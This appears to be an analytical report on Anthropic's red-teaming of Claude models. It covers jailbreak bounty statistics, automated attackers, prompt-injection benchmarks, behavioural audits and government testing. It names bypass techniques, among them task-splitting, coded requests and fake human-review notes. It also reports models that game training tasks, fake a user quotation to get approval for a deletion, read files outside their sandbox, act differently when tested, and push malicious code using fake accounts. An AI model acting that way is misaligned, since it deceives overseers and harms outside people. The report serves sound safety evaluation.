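The newest system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic describes its vulnerability rate as the lowest it has measured. However, that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000, the same number of attempts would produce about 3.7 on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%. The improvement is plausible, but the result could also be luck.

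The evidence is even weaker because attempts aren't independent. One person may send thousands of versions of the same idea, and a campaign's result can depend on whether a few very skilled people take part. Chance differences between campaigns are therefore likely to be larger than the formula implies.

The comparison with the two-filter system is even less conclusive. That system's rate would produce an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the same calculation gives a 48% chance of one or none. The bounty results alone are not good evidence that the newest system is harder to break than the one before it. The newest system's clearer advantage is that it needs about an eighth as much extra computing.

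Cunningham and colleagues also changed the contest for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The first three changes probably helped attackers, while the last may have discouraged people from reporting the partial successes that count as high-risk vulnerabilities.

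The one high-risk vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find. In the older design, the four attacks that got answers to every question took 27 hours on average. These are the participants' own estimates, and they leave out everyone who spent as long and found nothing. Even so, they show that a skilled person could still get most of the answers in a few days.

Anthropic has kept using the universal-jailbreak test for newer models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This is modest evidence, since the participants counted in the demo spent more than three times as long and found only one. A researcher soon claimed to have jailbroken the model. In such a dispute, as in the contests, the developer decides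 what counts as a success. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek.

### Human attackers with automated tools

The human tests also involved some automation. Some participants in the private bounty used other language models to help develop their attacks. To check whether automated traffic had inflated their estimate of the hours worked, Sharma and colleagues left out queries that arrived much faster than a person could send them. The estimate changed by less than 150 hours, so automated traffic added little to the total. The test of the newest system recorded 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, an average of one every 32 seconds, which suggests that programs sent at least some of them.

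Automation mattered more outside the bounty. No participant found a universal jailbreak that made the two-filter system answer in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack, which experts had spent months developing, had beaten Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

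These successes make it hard to treat the bounty results as a measure of what either people or machines can do alone. They also suggest that a contest open to several hundred people may miss what a small expert team can find with better tools and more time.

Anthropic's researchers also reuse human attacks in automated tests. Cunningham and colleagues compared designs for the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. This let them test many versions without running a new contest for each. But they warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to fit their defences to a limited set of cases, and conclude that "periodic human red-teaming must complement synthetic testing".

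## Anthropic's automated attackers today, and how they compare with people

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, a long document on how it tested the model before release. The newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, appeared on 1 September and gives detailed figures on who attacked the model and how well they did.

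Anthropic still hires crowdworkers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing, among other jobs. But the September results on jailbreaks and hidden instructions came from language models, specialist firms and recorded attacks by people.

### Attacks on the safeguards

Anthropic's in-house attacker, called rewind-attacker, is a helpful-only model instructed to imitate a human red teamer who wants help with hacking. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times. When a filter blocks a request, the attacker is notified and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

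Each task has a goal that a program can verify, such as encrypting the files in a test directory. This removes much of the doubt about whether an attack worked, which was a problem in both the crowdworker study and the first bounty. The attacker can still cheat, so Anthropic uses another model to check for cheating. In September it also added a monitor for attackers that break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer where the test runs. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks about as well as Fable 5.

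Outside firms attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards too. Red teamers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided its policy allowed one of them. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked harmless, without revealing the target to the model. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a second, less capable model supplying the decisive steps.

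Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. Giving the weaker model the same tasks alone would test this prediction. If the model failed, the four sessions would look more like a weakness in the safeguards.

A second firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some manual, and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker called Shade. In 24 scenarios with flawed code, Shade obtained no working exploit. It also sent the model 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use (with both harmful and legitimate uses), and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

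People found four exploits here and the program found none. The comparison is limited, though, because Gray Swan wrote its own tasks and Trajectory Labs had help from a second model. With different tasks, the program could have done better than people.

### Recorded human attacks and a trained program

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may then follow that instruction instead of the user's. Anthropic tests for this with both human and automated attacks, and the results differ greatly.

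The human attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions. The firm built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and model developers. It chose 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. With 15 tries, an attacker using them had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 overall, and 0.3% in coding tasks.

For the automated test, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained it on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The figures here are for models using extended thinking, without Anthropic's extra filters for injected instructions.

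| Model | Older Shade: successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The 0.3% and 57% figures don't show that programs are nearly 200 times better than people, because the two tests were run under different conditions. The human attacks are recordings of attempts against other models, and the people who wrote them had no chance to adjust them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports benchmark results only for models that competitors had not targeted, because targeted models usually do worse. Shade had practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, which a real attacker could rarely do.

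The target was also slightly different. When a filter for hacking content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger Shade test, and all the successful attacks were among these, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The 57% is still relevant to customers, who get the same substitution, but it is little evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attack.

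The ranking of the models also depends on the attacker. Opus 5 looked much safer than either version of Fable against the older Shade, but less safe than both against the stronger one.

The number of attempts also matters. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had had an independent 9.26% chance, the older Shade would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios within 200 tries. Nine held, so some scenarios were much harder than others. With the extra filters on, the stronger Shade's success rate fell from 57% to 12.80%, but it still broke 36 of 40 scenarios at least once. For a company worried about a single leak, the 36 matters more than the 12.80%. In *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, VentureBeat makes the related complaint that developers' results in general vary widely and can mislead the businesses that rely on them. Anthropic had already reported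 on 200-attempt campaigns for Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic warns against relying on fixed collections of attacks. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that stronger, adaptive attacks can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Yet its own prompt-injection testing has moved away from live human attackers in at least one respect. The prompt-injection section of its June 2026 system card included a live bug bounty, but the September card does not include one. For browser agents, Anthropic replayed attacks by professional red teamers that had first been tried on Claude Opus 4.7. These succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with the full set of safeguards.

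Shade relies partly on people. Gray Swan trains it on strategies that include human attacks from its competitions, and adds human insights during development.

A fair comparison would give people and programs the same targets, access, judge and budget. Budgets would be the hardest to equalize, because there is no natural way to compare 74 hours of expert work with 8,000 automated attempts, and the program's budget should include its training. The result would also depend on which people took part, since skill varied widely among the crowdworkers and a program could beat the average one much more easily than the best.

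### One model investigates another

Anthropic uses the automated behavioural audit to look for almost any bad behaviour, including lying to users, ignoring instructions and helping with crime, whereas breaking a filter is a narrower goal.

An investigator model starts with one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. To set up the scenario, it can write the target model's system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results. In some sessions the tools are real and run on sandbox computers, occasionally with copies of Anthropic's own code.

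The investigator then talks to the target to probe its behavior. If an approach fails, the investigator can rewind or start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply to see whether the target continues in the same way.

A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions. It applies nearly all of them to every transcript, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The scores therefore mean little in absolute terms, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models.

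The September audit of Mythos 5.1 ran to about 4,100 sessions. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios for an audit in April. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall but better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and more likely to believe unproven claims of authorisation.

Mythos 5 was the judge, and both it and a helpful-only variant of it served as investigators. The investigators, judge and target were all Claude models, so they could easily share blind spots. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was not the judge in this audit, but the bias could affect a later audit that used it as the judge.

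### What people still read

The whole alignment assessment generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic's experts read hundreds of them. People therefore read a few per cent at most, though models helped to choose and review the rest.

Reading by hand, Anthropic's staff still found an important problem during training. Some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. The company then built an automated test for this behavior, and every Claude model it tried guessed at passwords in 100% of trials. A wider audit led Anthropic to withdraw about half of its computer-use tasks for repair.

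Anthropic had tested new tasks for such loopholes before using them. It missed these partly because it had tested the tasks with older models, which weren't capable enough to find the tricks that the new model found. In automated red teaming generally, an attacker weaker than its target may miss what the target can do. Anthropic says more computing power and better prompts have since helped weaker models find more of the loopholes.

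The audit has gaps of its own. Most sessions are in English, and coverage is thin for very long tasks and for several models working together. Rare behaviour is harder still. If a model did something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 4,100 sessions would be

1 − 0.9999⁴¹⁰⁰ ≈ 34%

Before publication, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model replied that the list of blind spots did not mention that certain rare but serious behaviours were thinly covered. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions, and called this an inherent limit of such tests.

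Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a figure from the Fable 5.2 card. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during audit sessions for signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. This is a strong objection, because if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit overstates how well it behaves, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

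Monitoring real work partly makes up for this. In September, Anthropic reported that automated checks on its staff's use of Fable 5.1 had found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation from the user.

### Tests that need human participants

Some harms depend on how people react. In one automated test, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran a simulated influence campaign on social media, with other Claude models playing the public. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and because fooling a simulated voter doesn't show that the model could win a real person's trust.

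Biology tests still involve people too, but they measure what the model can do more than how well its safeguards resist attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November card on an exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

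These time savings are people's estimates of what would have happened otherwise, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group working without the model. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model remains below its next danger threshold, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### What government testers found

The fullest case for human experts comes from Anthropic's work with CAISI and AISI. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both bodies early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and models with protection ranging from none to full. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which can show an attacker that a change has helped even when the filter still blocks the request.

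The government teams found several kinds of weakness. For instance, some coded requests could get past early classifiers, as could false notes claiming that a person had already reviewed the content. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped related ones. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, some months before AISI published its own automated attack on the classifiers.

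In the same post, Anthropic said that public bounties produce many varied reports from a wide pool of talent, while specialist teams can find complex, subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge. This is an uncontrolled comparison between two groups of people. The government teams had expertise, their own automated tools, unusual access and months of contact with Anthropic's engineers. Any of these could explain why they found universal jailbreaks when participants in the first bounty did not.

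Outside testers have also caught problems that Anthropic's own tests missed. The September card cites the year's publicly disclosed incidents in hacking evaluations and a milder case in which Fable 5.1 read files outside a partner's sandbox. This happened once in thousands of trials, and the partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Because these testers were running automated evaluations, the cases are better evidence for independent testing than for using human attackers over automated ones.

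### The price of deep access

Deep access also carries risks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

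AISI (2026) reports that in the worst incident, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI says the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm. It has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring, and no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The danger came from running a capable model with fewer safeguards and an open connection, not from a human attacker. An in-house automated test could create the same danger. In July 2026, Anthropic had itself reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

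Anthropic has responded by requiring external evaluations to keep the blocking classifiers on, according to the September card. This lowers the risk of another accident, but it is in tension with the company's advice a year earlier that testers find more when they can also work on unprotected models. It also makes the results harder to interpret. In the older Shade test, with the classifiers on, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable 5.1, and outside testers learned very little about the model they were trying to attack.
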